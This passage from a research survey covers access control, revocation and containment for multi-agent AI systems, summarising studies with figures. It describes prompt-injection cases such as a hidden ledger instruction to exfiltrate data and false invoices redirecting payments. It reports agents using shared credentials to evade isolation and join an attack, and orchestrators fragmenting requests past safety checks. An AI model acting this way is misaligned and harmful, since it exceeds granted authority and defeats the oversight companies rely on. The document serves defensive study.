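A person can sometimes judge what software can't, such as whether a supplier really has a new bank account. The system can keep its questions few by asking only about risky actions. *LivePI* (2026) tested a set of security rules on 123 ordinary tasks. Of the agent's 899 tool calls, the rules sent 8 for review and blocked 1.

That is about one review for every 15 tasks, which one user could easily manage. A company whose agents complete 15,000 similar tasks a day would face nearly 1,000 reviews. The test measured how often the system asked for a review, but not whether a reviewer would have given the right answer. Asking about every doubtful source would require far more reviews than asking about risky actions, since an agent with 500 outside sources could raise 500 questions before it did anything.

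The user may also rely on the same bad information as the agent. *PerMIT* (2026) allows a value from an untrusted source to reach a sensitive action only after the user confirms that exact value. But content on the screen can influence what the user types next, which the system then trusts. If a false invoice shows a new account number and a clerk copies it into a payment request, the system accepts the attacker's number with the clerk's full authority. The clerk would do better to call the supplier on a phone number the company already had.

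## Can permissions that are harmless one by one add up to a harmful whole?

Even if every source is sound and every agent holds exactly the permissions its part of the work needs, the agents' results may combine into something that nobody was cleared to see. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, calls this problem aggregation inference. It can happen without an attacker, so preventing all prompt injection would not solve it.

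### Two datasets and a third agent

In Tallam's basic case, agent A retrieves data from dataset X, agent B retrieves data from dataset Y, and agent C combines the two into an answer for a user. The company can check that A may read X and that B may read Y. But these checks don't show whether the combination reveals something that neither dataset reveals alone, or whether C and the user may see it.

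For example, X might be an anonymous health survey of a company's 10,000 employees that records each person's job title, office and year of birth with their answers. Y might be the staff directory, which lists the same three details with names. With 50 job titles, 20 offices and 40 birth years, there are 40,000 combinations. If employees are spread evenly across them, about 78% have a unique combination, so C can match their health answers to their names. The user may only have asked whom to contact about stress in each office.

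Attenuation doesn't prevent this, because both grants are already as narrow as they can be.

Statisticians and people who handle classified documents knew about this problem long before AI agents. Tallam argues that agents make it harder, partly because they combine information inside a neural network whose behaviour nobody has formally specified. Agents may also discover new sources as they work, so nobody can list them all in advance, and the user may never learn which ones contributed to the answer. Tallam considers the general problem unsolved.

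Tallam also describes three failures in a real company's software, all caused by ordinary engineering decisions. In one, when the software failed to connect a user's session to a particular workspace, it fell back to wider access instead of stopping. These cases support the claim that authorization can fail without an attacker, but none involved combining data.

### Approving access without having it

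An agent can also be dangerous because of what it is allowed to approve. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) uses the term "gatekeeping" for cases where an agent can't reach a resource itself but can let another agent reach it.

Suppose the accounts department adds an agent that reads the matcher's reports and approves payments, which a separate agent then makes. A review of the approving agent's permissions would find little to worry about, because it can't open the payment system. Yet no payment can be made without its approval. This gatekeeping changes what another agent can do, whereas in the survey case no agent's permissions change and the harm comes entirely from the information.

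Parisel looks for two dangerous arrangements. In one, the approving agent can influence the agent whose access it approves, so it can both grant access and steer what happens next. In the other, the agent that wants access can influence its approver. The accounts department has this second problem if the matcher's report affects both whether a payment goes ahead and its amount. Giving the two duties to different agents helps less than it seems to when one agent writes what the other reads.

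### Requests split into acceptable parts

An orchestrator can create a harmful combination by dividing up a request. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Semantic Intent Fragmentation* with 14 invented company scenarios in finance, security and human resources. In 10 of them (71%), the orchestrator turned one ordinary-sounding request into a plan that broke company policy, although every subtask passed the safety checks on its own. Some plans combined personnel records that were each permitted separately but could together identify an employee.

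The 71% comes from 14 scenarios, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 88%. The researchers also designed the scenarios to produce this failure, so the figure doesn't measure how often ordinary requests go wrong. Small models wrote the plans, and other models judged them.

In the same study, a checker that read the whole plan caught all 10 violations. That result was guaranteed, because a scenario counted as a violation only if this checker flagged it. A separate set of fixed rules about where data may flow caught 9 of the 10, which is better evidence that software can detect such plans. Tallam cites the 71% as direct evidence of aggregation inference, but only 3 of the 14 scenarios were about joining personal data. The rest involved retrieving too much, sending data to the wrong place, or acting without a required approval.

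No check that covers only one subtask at a time can find a violation that exists only in the combination, so the study's main point holds whatever the percentage. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) makes a similar argument about agents that each know only part of a company's policy. Every action looks compliant to the agent taking it, so a monitor has no malicious intent to detect.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that two agents can together reach a forbidden capability that neither could reach alone, if some step requires something from each. Companies can't respond by banning steps that need several inputs at once, because useful work is full of them. Spera found such steps in 42.6% of the records of multi-tool work from two benchmarks, and most are presumably as harmless as comparing an invoice with a ledger.

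### Listing the forbidden combinations

A company could instead list the combinations it wants to forbid. The number of possible combinations of $k$ permissions out of $n$ is

$$\binom{n}{k} = \frac{n!}{k!\,(n-k)!}$$

| Permissions | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 105 | 455 |
| 200 | 19,900 | 1,313,400 |

Noyan's study has 15 permissions, which make 105 pairs, and one person could review those in an afternoon. 200 permissions would make 19,900 pairs and 1,313,400 triples. At a minute each, the pairs would take about eight working weeks to review and the triples more than ten years. The list also needs constant upkeep, since adding one more permission to the 200 creates 200 new pairs and 19,900 new triples.

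Reviewing permissions only in pairs would miss some of the worst cases. In the survey example, any two of job title, office and birth year would single out fewer than 1% of employees, so a reviewer would find each pair acceptable. All three together would single out 78%.

If the company sorts its 200 permissions into ten classes, such as "reads personal data" and "sends data outside", it has only 45 pairs of classes to consider. But broad rules also catch legitimate work, as Noyan's three combination rules did.

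### Whether a right can leak

When permissions can change, there is a limit to what any program can work out about their consequences. In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied the "safety problem" of determining whether a given user or program can ever acquire a particular right to a particular object.

Their model is a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each object. Each cell lists the rights that user or program has over that object. A fixed set of commands can change the table. One command might add the right to read a file if an approver has agreed, and another might create a new program with its own row. The question is whether any sequence of these commands puts a given right into a cell where it doesn't belong.

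Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every system of this kind, whether a right can leak. The table and its commands can simulate any computer program so that the right leaks exactly when the program stops. A general test for leaks would therefore also test whether any program stops, which Turing had proved impossible. Purdue University's lecture notes *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model* state that the problem remains undecidable even if commands can add rights but not remove them.

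The proof rules out a method that works for all systems, but many individual systems are easy to analyse. It also relies on an unlimited supply of new rows and columns. Five agents with 15 possible permissions each have only 75 yes-or-no entries, so a search through all of the roughly $4 \times 10^{22}$ possible states would eventually finish. If an orchestrator can start new agents without limit, the search is no longer guaranteed to finish.

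Researchers have found several restricted models in which the question can be decided:

- **One change per command.** Harrison and colleagues showed that the problem is decidable if each command makes a single change to the table. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected an error in the proof of how hard it is. This restriction is severe, since even creating a file and giving its creator the right to read it takes two changes.
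- **Take and grant.** Jones, Lipton and Snyder described a specific system in the same year whose safety can be decided in time proportional to its size, as O'Reilly's *Chapter 3. Foundational Results* recounts. In this model, rights move only under a few fixed rules for taking, granting, creating and removing.
- **Attenuating creation.** The reading list *The safety problem in access control* includes Sandhu's 1988 analysis of "acyclic attenuating schemes". In these, a new program starts with no more rights than its creator, and the types of program can't create one another in a circle.

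The last of these is encouraging for agent systems, because attenuation can both limit a system's permissions and make it easier to analyse. A company that wants to be able to check for leaks should therefore restrict how its agents create other agents and pass on rights.

However, all these results are about rights, so they apply more to gatekeeping than to aggregation. In the survey example no right leaks, so a system could pass every test of this kind and still produce a list of named employees with their health answers.

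### Analysing influence before deployment

Parisel proposes a different analysis, which a company would do before its agents start work. The aim is "least autonomy", which limits both what each agent may do directly and what agents could do by influencing one another.

The method starts by placing the company's resources in a tree of divisions and departments, and measuring how far apart they are. If $D$ is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, with the whole company at depth 0, the distance between two actions on them is

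$$d = F \cdot 2^{-(2D+1)}$$

$F$ ranges from 1 to 2 and rises with the sensitivity of the resources. In Parisel's worked example, a sensitive finance resource and a sensitive engineering resource belong to the same division at depth 1, so the distance between them is $1.75 \times 1/8 \approx 0.22$. Two sensitive resources that have only the company in common are 0.875 apart.

The analysis then draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can either write something the second reads or exchange messages with it, and the greatest distance between the relevant permissions reaches a threshold the company chooses. For a shared file, the relevant permissions are everything the first agent can write and everything the second can read. For messages, they are all the permissions of both agents.

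Software can follow the arrows to find every permission an agent might be able to use through other agents. It reports a problem if those permissions are too far apart, if the company hasn't approved an arrow, or if the arrows create one of the gatekeeping arrangements. It also reports agents whose combined reach spans two areas the company has declared separate. For 50 agents with ten permissions each, this takes at most 245,000 comparisons, which a computer can do easily.

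In Parisel's example, one agent requests a release and another decides on it. Each stays within the limit on its individual reach, but the analysis flags the pair because the requester can write evidence that the decider reads. A review that checks each permission separately could easily miss this.

The survey case is a harder test. Suppose the company declares that the survey and the directory must stay separate, and that A and B each exchange messages with C. Parisel treats every message channel as two-way, so A can reach B through C. If the distances meet the threshold, the analysis correctly flags the group.

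Small changes to the design defeat the analysis. If A and B each save a file for C to read, influence runs only towards C, and C's permissions cover only those files. The analysis then finds no conflict unless the company has labelled the files as survey and directory data. Even with those labels, it may draw no arrows, because two files in one folder are close together and the formula ignores the distant data that A and B read. If C only receives messages and has no permissions, its distance from every other agent is zero, so any threshold above zero excludes it from the analysis.

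The analysis can also raise too many alarms. If an orchestrator with some permissions of its own exchanges messages with every sub-agent, and the distances meet the threshold, the analysis treats every agent as able to use every other agent's permissions. Splitting the October task between a matcher and a writer would then not change the result. Limiting the matcher's report to four numbers wouldn't help either, because the model records only whether two agents can communicate, not what they can send.

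Parisel acknowledges that the analysis ignores message filtering and the order of events, and describes a positive result as a reason for review rather than proof of a problem. No experiment has tested the analysis yet, so its false-alarm rate on real systems is unknown. It seems useful for finding gatekeeping problems that a company has overlooked, but unreliable as a test for aggregation.

### Checking the history behind each action

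Software can also check, while the agents are working, what they have actually combined. *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called PCAS that does this. It records every message, tool call and result as a point in a graph, linked to whatever it depended on. When an agent proposes an action, PCAS follows the links back, through other agents if necessary, to collect the action's whole history. An enforcement point then checks that history against rules written in a variant of Datalog, a logic language. If it blocks the action, the agent receives an explanation and can try something else.

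Writing $H(a)$ for the history of a proposed action $a$, a rule for the survey example could be

$$\text{survey} \in H(a) \;\wedge\; \text{directory} \in H(a) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{refuse } a$$

This rule works for any number of agents, whether they pass data through messages or files, as long as PCAS records each step. Unlike Noyan's rules, it lets an agent hold both permissions and use either one, and it blocks only actions that depend on both.

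PCAS can trace confidential information even after a model summarizes it. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* gives the example of a model that rewrites "Project Titan bug fix" as "recent stability improvements". Readers couldn't tell that the new phrase came from a confidential project, and a filter that searches for the project's name would miss it. PCAS would still have a record that the summary depended on the confidential document.

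Tallam cites PCAS as a way to track dependencies when data is combined, and says it raised policy compliance from 48% to 93%. Palumbo and colleagues report those figures for a different problem. They chose six customer-service tasks from a benchmark about airlines and shops, each designed to induce a particular policy violation. Three models attempted each task five times. Agents without PCAS had the policy in their instructions, while agents with PCAS were guided only by its refusals and explanations.

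| Task | Passed without PCAS, out of 15 | Passed with PCAS, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Book a flight without unrequested extras | 10 | 12 |
| Refuse to cancel an accidental booking | 1 | 15 |
| Refuse to cancel for a social event | 1 | 15 |
| Change an order using the original payment method | 12 | 15 |
| Change several orders with different payment methods | 13 | 15 |
| Handle a return and an exchange | 6 | 12 |
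| Total, out of 90 | 43 (48%) | 84 (93%) |

Of the 41 additional passes, 28 came from the two cancellation tasks, in which customers disguised their reasons or kept asking for an exception. The percentages are pass rates, so both ordinary mistakes and policy violations lower them. All six failures that remained with PCAS were mistakes by GPT-5.2, such as leaving out a passenger, and none broke the policy. PCAS made the tasks about 20% slower but no more expensive, because removing the long policy from the instructions saved more than the retries cost.

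These are good results for enforcing rules that someone has already written, but they don't test aggregation. Each task had one agent serving one customer. Another case study used several agents in a system that looks for side effects of drugs. Without PCAS, those agents queried a US Food and Drug Administration database 42 times without authorization, and PCAS blocked such requests. But the rule required agents to register their use of the database first, and didn't restrict how they combined data.

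The closest test used a rule that blocks e-mail to outsiders if its history contains both an untrusted file and sensitive data. With only written instructions against leaking data, an agent running GPT-4.1-mini sent secret merger plans to an attacker in all five trials. With the rule, it never sent them and still completed a legitimate e-mail task every time. The rule depends on a combination, but five trials of one attack on a single agent are weak evidence about groups of agents.

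PCAS may also block harmless actions, because it treats a model's response as depending on everything in the conversation, whether or not the model used it. If C read the survey on Monday and looked up a phone number in the directory on Tuesday in the same conversation, the rule would block C's next message even if it concerned neither. Starting a new conversation for each task would reduce this problem.

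The graph misses some combinations. A user could ask one agent for the survey and another for the directory, then match them in a spreadsheet, and no agent's action would depend on both. In a later version of the paper, which calls the system FORGE, Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks running at the same time may go unrecorded, so a check could miss part of the history. The graph may also not extend beyond the company. Reid and colleagues point out that when several organizations deploy agents in a shared environment, none of them can control the whole system alone.

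Above all, somebody has to know that the survey and the directory are dangerous together. Palumbo and colleagues wrote their rules with help from an AI programming tool and reviewed them by hand, and PCAS can't check whether a set of rules is complete. The number of pairs to check, 19,900, is therefore still a problem, although a company can start with its most sensitive data. A company could use Parisel's analysis to find pairs to consider, but that also requires people to declare which areas must stay apart.

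A correct refusal can mislead the user too. In another of Tallam's examples, an analyst asks for a summary of liabilities that could change a company's valuation. The retrieval agent can read the main documents but not a restricted committee memo about one such liability. If the agents leave the memo out and present the summary as complete, the analyst may value the company wrongly. The agents should report that a source is missing, but the analyst then learns that a restricted document about liabilities exists.

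## What happens to scoping and revocation across thousands of agents and many machines?

The October task needs three agents inside one company. At that size, an administrator could write every scope by hand and stop the work by closing one program. In a large deployment, agents start and finish too quickly for anyone to follow, and many machines hold copies of their permissions.

### How large deployments are

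Public figures are scarce and measure different things. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity tests with agents that were supposed to work in isolation. The agents held valid credentials for a shared repository of reusable code packages and used it as a message board. After the experiments were halted and the repository wiped, newly started agents built another board within two days, where about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Because all 1,200 agents could use the same repository, any two could communicate, which makes about 719,000 possible pairs.

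*Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) reports that the need to authorize tens of millions of machine-driven actions per second is straining older access systems at Google. The paper doesn't give the number of agents producing these actions. If each agent took 50 actions per second, 10 million actions per second would require 200,000 agents.

The main experiments in this area use between one and a few dozen agents, so most conclusions about thousands of agents are extrapolations.

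### What changes with size

Agents may run for only minutes or seconds, but companies often give them credentials meant for permanent software. *The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock's 2026 description of a design from the network company Cloudflare, describes this mismatch. A service account for a payroll system typically has a long-lived key and a broad scope. If a short-lived agent gets such a key, the key stays valid after the work ends. Suppose a company starts 1,000 agents a minute, each of which runs for ten seconds with a token valid for an hour. At any moment, about 167 agents are running, but 60,000 tokens are valid.

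The group doing a task also changes during the task. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Communication Networks* that an agent may run on several devices, move between a local machine and a data centre, and act for different people under different authority, so a network address no longer identifies who holds a permission. People also change teams, and Tallam points out that an agent can expose data simply because it received a membership change too late.

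Finally, the machines may belong to different owners. If the company hired an accounting firm to match its invoices, and the firm's agent used an outside scanning service, each of the three organizations could normally cancel only the credentials it had issued.

### How many calls an agent can make after revocation

Revocation means withdrawing a permission before it expires. Many services check a token's signature and expiry time without contacting the issuer, which makes them fast, but they go on accepting a revoked token until it expires. An agent that makes 50 calls a second with a token valid for 300 seconds can therefore make

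$$50 \times 300 = 15{,}000$$

calls after its authority should have ended, if the company revokes the token just after issuing it. A person making one request a second could make 300.

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) compares this to a problem in processor design. Processors keep local copies of shared memory, and each copy becomes outdated when another processor changes the original. A token is likewise a local copy of a permission. Some graphics processors handle this by refreshing their copies at set points in the work instead of at set times, and the paper applies the same idea to credentials.

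Each credential allows $n$ uses. If the agent has used $k$ of them when the company revokes its authority, it has $n-k$ left. It must then request a new credential, and the issuer refuses. The number of unauthorized calls, $D$, therefore satisfies

$$D \le n - k \le n$$

however fast the agent works. Parakhin simulated this with one agent that updated sales records at 100 calls per tick, the simulation's unit of time. The issuer revoked its authority at the start.

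| Method | Limit on unauthorized calls | Calls in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Token expires after 60 ticks | speed × lifetime | 6,000 |
| Agent checks with the issuer periodically | speed × time until the next check takes effect | 2,400 |
| Issuer broadcasts the revocation | speed × network delay | 500 |
| Credential allows 50 uses | number of uses | 50 |

The reported 120-fold reduction is the fall from 6,000 to 50. It depends on the chosen values, and would have been 60-fold with a token that lasted 30 ticks. In a banking simulation with ten slower agents, the use limit gave no benefit. It averaged 32.3 unauthorized calls, compared with 29.9 for expiring tokens and 14.9 for a broadcast. In a third simulation the reduction was 184-fold, but the expiring tokens lasted ten times as long as the simulation.

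The use limit is still valuable because it caps an agent's calls even if the agent suddenly speeds up. It works best with an expiry time, since an agent that makes one call an hour could keep a 50-use credential for two days.

Renewals are the main overhead. If each credential allows 50 uses, 2% of operations require a renewal. The share rises to 10% if each allows only 10 uses. An agent making 50 calls a second would renew a 50-use credential every second instead of every 300 seconds. For 1,000 such agents, the issuer would handle 1,000 renewals a second instead of about three.

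The limit also applies to each credential separately, so 1,000 compromised agents could still make 50,000 calls between them. Even a single call can redirect a payment, which is a good reason for AgentCap's one-use payment tokens.

### When a revocation arrives but doesn't take effect

Broadcasting a revocation avoids most of these renewals, but the company has to know that the broadcast worked. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested this on 16 cloud machines. Eight gateways, which are enforcement points in front of tools, stored copies of an agent's permissions. Two receivers each passed incoming revocations to four gateways.

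The researchers then cut the link between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored the revocation, so the issuer saw a successful delivery. Its four gateways kept the old permission, and 112 of 225 calls (49.8%) took effect after the revocation. This happened in all 30 rounds, and in all 30 rounds on a second set of machines. After they restored the link, no further calls took effect.

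The 49.8% only reflects the share of calls assigned to the disconnected gateways. The more important finding is that the issuer's records looked the same whether or not the revocation had worked. In a further test, an agent running GPT-4.1 mini worked on ten file and database tasks. When the revocation reached the gateways, they blocked all 31 of the agent's later calls. When it didn't, they let through 344 calls, which made 145 changes.

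Liu and colleagues would therefore call a revocation complete only when every registered gateway has confirmed it and independent records from the affected systems show no further changes for a set period. This test covers only the gateways the company knows about.

Revoking an agent's token may not stop work the agent has already handed to another system. If a payment agent schedules a transfer with a bank for Friday and the company revokes the agent's token on Thursday, the bank may send the money without checking the token again. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, show that cancelling a task, closing its program and revoking its token can all succeed while a queued action still goes ahead.

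The protocol begins by retiring the original authority so nobody can issue new grants under it. Each system that carries out actions then installs a "fence", a check that rejects anything depending on the retired authority. Finally, the protocol accounts for every message still in transit between systems. In small tests with a delayed action, the action went ahead in both runs that only cancelled the task and in the one run that only stopped new grants. The fences rejected it in both runs that added them.

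### Withdrawing one of several grants

In a large deployment, several teams may share an agent. For example, the accounts and sales departments might both use the October writer. When the accounts department withdraws its grant, the writer should lose its permissions for the October work but keep those for the sales work.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, work out who should lose authority by treating the grants as a graph. Let $G$ be the graph, $e$ the withdrawn grant, and $\text{reach}(G)$ the set of agents that a chain of valid grants connects to a trusted starting point. The agents that should lose authority are

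$$\text{reach}(G) \setminus \text{reach}(G \setminus \{e\})$$

These are the agents whose chains of grants all passed through $e$. Cancelling everything below the withdrawn grant would also stop the writer's sales work. Cancelling only the agents that one organization can see would miss any that another organization runs further down the chain.

Both situations were common in the tests, which ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph. An agent had more than one parent in 13 of them, and grants crossed between organizations in 8. Over 500 runs, the rule kept shared agents running in all 320 cases where a full cancellation would have stopped them. The researchers chose these workflows, so the proportions may differ in real companies.

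Software also has to process simultaneous withdrawals together. If accounts and sales both withdraw their grants and the software checks each one separately, it will find the other grant still in place both times and leave the writer running.

The rule assumes that either grant is enough by itself, so it doesn't suit work that needs both departments' approval. It also leaves open what happens to unfinished drafts. Zhu and Wang would let work on them continue only if the software explicitly moves it to another sufficient grant. Without that requirement, the writer could finish the October drafts under its sales authority.

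### Central decisions and local copies

If every permission check goes to one central service, the results are consistent and current. But each check has to wait for the network, and if the service fails, every agent stops. Local copies of the permissions are faster and survive an outage, but they go stale.

Google's Zanzibar is the best-known attempt to combine the two for human users. Pang, Cáceres and colleagues described it in *Zanzibar* (2019), when it checked permissions for services such as Drive and YouTube. It held more than 2 trillion permission entries, copied them to over 30 locations, and handled more than 10 million requests a second on over 10,000 servers. It answered about 95% of checks within 10 milliseconds. Its availability over three years was above 99.999%, which allows less than 16 minutes of downtime in total.

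Stale copies of permission data cause the "new enemy" problem. Alice removes Bob from a document's list of readers, and Charlie then adds confidential text to the document. If Bob's request reaches a server with the old list, Bob can read the new text. Zanzibar prevents this by giving the application a timestamp to store with each new version of a document. A later check must use permission data at least as recent as that timestamp. Roughly 99% of checks involve timestamps more than ten seconds old, so a nearby copy can usually answer them. The rest often need a slower trip to another region.

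Short-lived agents fit this pattern less well. Their permissions are often only seconds old, so a larger share of checks would need the slow route. They also change the permission data more often. In 2018 Zanzibar's users made at most 25,000 changes a second, compared with millions of reads and checks. If every agent needed four entries, each created at the start and deleted at the end, it would make eight changes, so 25,000 changes a second would cover about 3,100 new agents a second. The 25,000 figure reflects demand at the time, not a capacity limit, but the workload would clearly be different. Signed tokens avoid both problems because they carry the permission with them, but revoking them becomes a problem again.

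In Google's newer design, Beyond Zero, software decides on each action separately and does most of the slow reasoning in advance. Valente and Zalewski give the example of an employee who currently works only with customers A, B and C. An AI system extracts this fact from company records and stores it, so a quick rule can use it when the employee or the employee's agent asks for a file. If the employee is reassigned, the stored fact will be wrong until the system updates it. Google's *Going Beyond Zero* describes early internal prototypes and deployments, so the design has a much shorter track record than Zanzibar.

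A company can use different revocation methods for different operations. Parakhin suggests immediate revocation for financial operations and periodic checks for analytics. This seems sensible, since a few seconds of outdated authority matter far more for a payment than for a sales chart.

### Cloudflare's access model

Cloudflare's design tries to reduce the decisions made while an agent is working. A person writes a template for each kind of task, listing the operations and data it may use. A thousand runs of the October task would need only one template. When a task starts, software limits the run to permissions that are in the template and held by both the requester and the agent service, then applies any limits set by the data's owner. The agent's credential expires when the run ends.

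The software that carries out tool calls checks each operation and its arguments against the policy, and the network blocks connections to destinations the policy doesn't allow. If the software's check has a bug, the network may still stop data from leaving.

The ceiling can fall during a task but never rise. Silverlock calls this the Trust Ratchet and illustrates it with an agent that compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers:

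1. The agent requests the processor's report, which the company has classified as protected.
2. The software holds the report back and removes the agent's access to the processor and to its support desk.
3. Every enforcement point involved stops using the old permissions and confirms the change.
4. The software releases the report, and the agent reads the ledgers.
5. A hidden instruction in a ledger tells the agent to attach the account history to a support case. Both enforcement points refuse.

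The agent can still post its result to the finance team, but only as a status and totals in fixed fields. If a confirmation fails to arrive at step 3, the agent never receives the report. A lost message can therefore stop the task, but it doesn't compromise security. If each enforcement point has a 99.9% chance of confirming on time, independently of the others, a task with 5 enforcement points succeeds in 99.5% of attempts and a task with 100 succeeds in about 90%.

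The design withholds anything protected from the agent until the gateways are up to date, which addresses the stale gateways that Liu and colleagues found. Silverlock presents it as a reference architecture and gives no measurements of delay or blocked work.

### Containing a fault that has already spread

Airlock, Zhan and colleagues' system, deals with a fault after it has spread. Agents at each site must send all messages and actions through a local program. The agents form a tree across the sites, and at each hand-off the local program attenuates the permissions being passed on, without contacting a central service. It also records what each agent reads and sends these records to a central coordinator, which builds a graph linking each agent to the agents whose output it used.

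When an alert identifies a bad output, the coordinator follows the graph forward to every agent the output has reached. It can then use full quarantine, which pauses all those agents and blocks their actions, or an optimized cut. For the cut, it looks for the set of restrictions that separates those agents from protected actions while stopping as little healthy work as possible. It considers only restrictions that can reach the site before the harmful action happens. Because agents keep working during the calculation, Airlock may first apply broader restrictions. Once every site has confirmed and the coordinator has read its records up to that point, Airlock lifts the restrictions it doesn't need.

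Zhan and colleagues compared Airlock with the controls built into LangGraph and A2A, Google's standard for communication between agents. The test workflows had seven agents at three sites. The next table covers faults in the data that agents passed on.

| Control | Runs with no harmful action after the alert | Healthy work kept without redoing it (median) |
|---|---|---|
| A2A, cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
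| A2A, cancel all agents | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| LangGraph, cancel the run | 18 of 18 | 0% |
| LangGraph, return to a checkpoint | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock, optimized cut | 42 of 42 | 100% |

Cancelling only the faulty agent usually failed because other agents had already read its output. The two Airlock methods differed more when affected agents kept starting new agents, in which case quarantine kept 54% of healthy work and the optimized cut kept all of it.

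The researchers also ran 161 trials in a building where language models controlled real lamps and posted room announcements based on a shared calendar. In some trials, they corrupted a booking. With Airlock, no wrong command went through after the alert in any of the six model set-ups. When the corruption began with the top planner, quarantine left all six user questions unanswered, while the optimized cut let the assistant answer five correctly.

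The researchers supplied an accurate alert in these comparisons, but producing one is often the hard part. Airlock's own detectors caught 35 of 36 faults in which an agent exceeded its permissions or time limit, but a false invoice amount breaks neither limit. An alert also can't undo earlier actions. In one smart-home test with a late alert, 7 faulty lamp commands had typically gone through before the alert, and 13 more could still be prevented. The tests didn't include attackers who tried to evade the system.

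The coordinator is the obvious obstacle to larger deployments. In a stress test with 63 agents at 63 simulated sites, it fell 52 to 91 seconds behind, long enough for an agent making 50 calls a second to make roughly 2,600 to 4,500 calls. Harmful actions occurred after the alert in 21 of 22 overloaded runs, although Airlock never wrongly reported that it had contained a fault. Zhan and colleagues suggest dividing the records among several coordinators. That seems feasible, but the coordinators would have to exchange information whenever a fault crossed between their groups.

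### Keeping policies up to date

Someone also has to maintain the scopes. The number of task templates grows with the variety of work, even if not with the number of runs. A company with 40 departments and 25 kinds of task in each would have 1,000 templates. Reviewing each for half an hour every quarter would take 2,000 hours a year, about one person's full-time job.

Permissions also remain after agents stop needing them. The company may give the October agent access to an old ledger while it changes software, then forget to revoke it. Tallam calls this drift, which also occurs when staff update agents without reviewing their authorization. Silverlock notes that policy owners may even grant too much access on purpose to avoid support tickets.

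Cloudflare's design uses activity logs to propose changes to permissions. If many successful runs never use a permission, the system suggests removing it. If failed runs are repeatedly refused for lack of the same permission, it may suggest adding it. A person decides whether to make each change, which applies only to future tasks. Silverlock warns that both signals can mislead, because an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine, and an unused permission may be there for a rare emergency. A permission that one run in 100 needs has a 37% chance of going unused in 100 runs, and about a 5% chance in 300.

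Different organizations may also mean different things by the same permission. Even inside Google, each application that uses Zanzibar defines its own relations, such as "viewer" and "editor", and its own rules for how one implies another. Pang and colleagues counted more than 1,500 sets of definitions, typically about 500 lines long. Zanzibar at least gives these applications a common language, which two companies may lack. "Read the ledger" might then include suppliers' bank details at one company and exclude them at the other, so an agent can receive a grant that looks narrower than its parent's but gives it more data.

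If thirty organizations compared definitions in pairs, they would need 435 agreements. With a shared vocabulary, each would need only one translation. The difficulty is getting organizations to adopt the vocabulary and keep their translations accurate when their systems change.

### Engineering costs and unsolved problems

Companies can solve much of this with money and staff, by adding servers to handle credential renewals, dividing up Airlock's records, and paying people to review templates. Zanzibar is good evidence that a permission service can be very large and reliable when one company controls all of it. Agreeing on definitions across companies is slower, but it doesn't require a scientific discovery.

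Revocation and availability conflict when a gateway loses its network connection, and adding servers doesn't remove the conflict. Liu and colleagues note that no protocol can guarantee that a revocation reaches a disconnected gateway. The company can only decide what the gateway does until it reconnects. If the gateway stops accepting calls after ten seconds without contact, a revoked agent making 50 calls a second can make up to 500 more, and any network failure longer than ten seconds also stops every legitimate agent behind that gateway. A shorter limit allows fewer calls from revoked agents, but it also means that briefer network failures stop the legitimate ones.

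Some outside services also give no way to check whether work has stopped. Zhu and Wang show that if a service can't report on queued work, block it, or guarantee when it expires, nobody can certify that a revocation has taken full effect on that service. In that case, their protocol returns "indeterminate" instead of assuming success. A company can refuse to use such services for risky work, but it can't solve the problem on its own.

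Agents that serve several people at once are even harder to scope. In Silverlock's example, Alice is allowed to see revenue figures and Bob is not. A shared agent summarizes a conversation using Alice's data, and Bob then asks it a question. Answering from that summary could reveal the figures, but limiting the agent to what both are allowed to see would make it much less useful to Alice. Confidentiality labels could help, but they would have to stay attached when a model combines the data into new text. Silverlock knows of no widely deployed system that preserves them from retrieval to final answer. Running a separate agent for each person avoids the problem but loses the shared context.

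Revocation also doesn't remove what an agent has already learned. Parakhin points out that an agent that has read 50 records still has them in its context after losing access. The company can delete that context, but the agent may already have put the information into summaries that other agents used. Tallam asks what should happen to such results when the agent loses the underlying permission partway through a task. Records like Airlock's could help find these results, but they don't show whether a report produced with valid permission should stay available after that permission is revoked.

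## Do agents and their operators keep to least privilege in practice?

An enforcement point keeps an agent inside its scope, but the scope is often wider than the task. The risk then depends on how much extra authority the operator granted and whether the agent uses it. Researchers have tested in simulations whether agents use extra authority. There is less evidence about how much operators grant, and much of it comes from companies that sell security products.

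### Which tool an agent picks

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested whether agents choose a narrow tool when a broad one is also available. In one example, a user asks about a calendar, and the agent can answer using either a tool that only reads the calendar or one that opens the whole workspace, including e-mail and files.

The ToolPrivBench benchmark has 544 scenarios in areas such as databases, healthcare and cloud infrastructure. Each offers three lower-privilege tools and three higher-privilege ones, and any of the six can do the task. Two models and then human reviewers checked that all six were sufficient, because an agent that needs a higher-privilege tool does nothing wrong by using it. The agent has up to five turns, during which lower-privilege tools return temporary faults unrelated to permissions, such as connection errors. A scenario counts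 as over-privileged if the agent uses a higher-privilege tool before it has tried all three lower-privilege ones.

The next table gives each model's rate across all scenarios and in two of the five risk categories. In one category the broad tools need elevated rights, such as an administrator's, and in the other they affect more users or systems than the task involves.

| Model | All scenarios | Elevated rights | Extra users or systems |
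|---|---|---|---|
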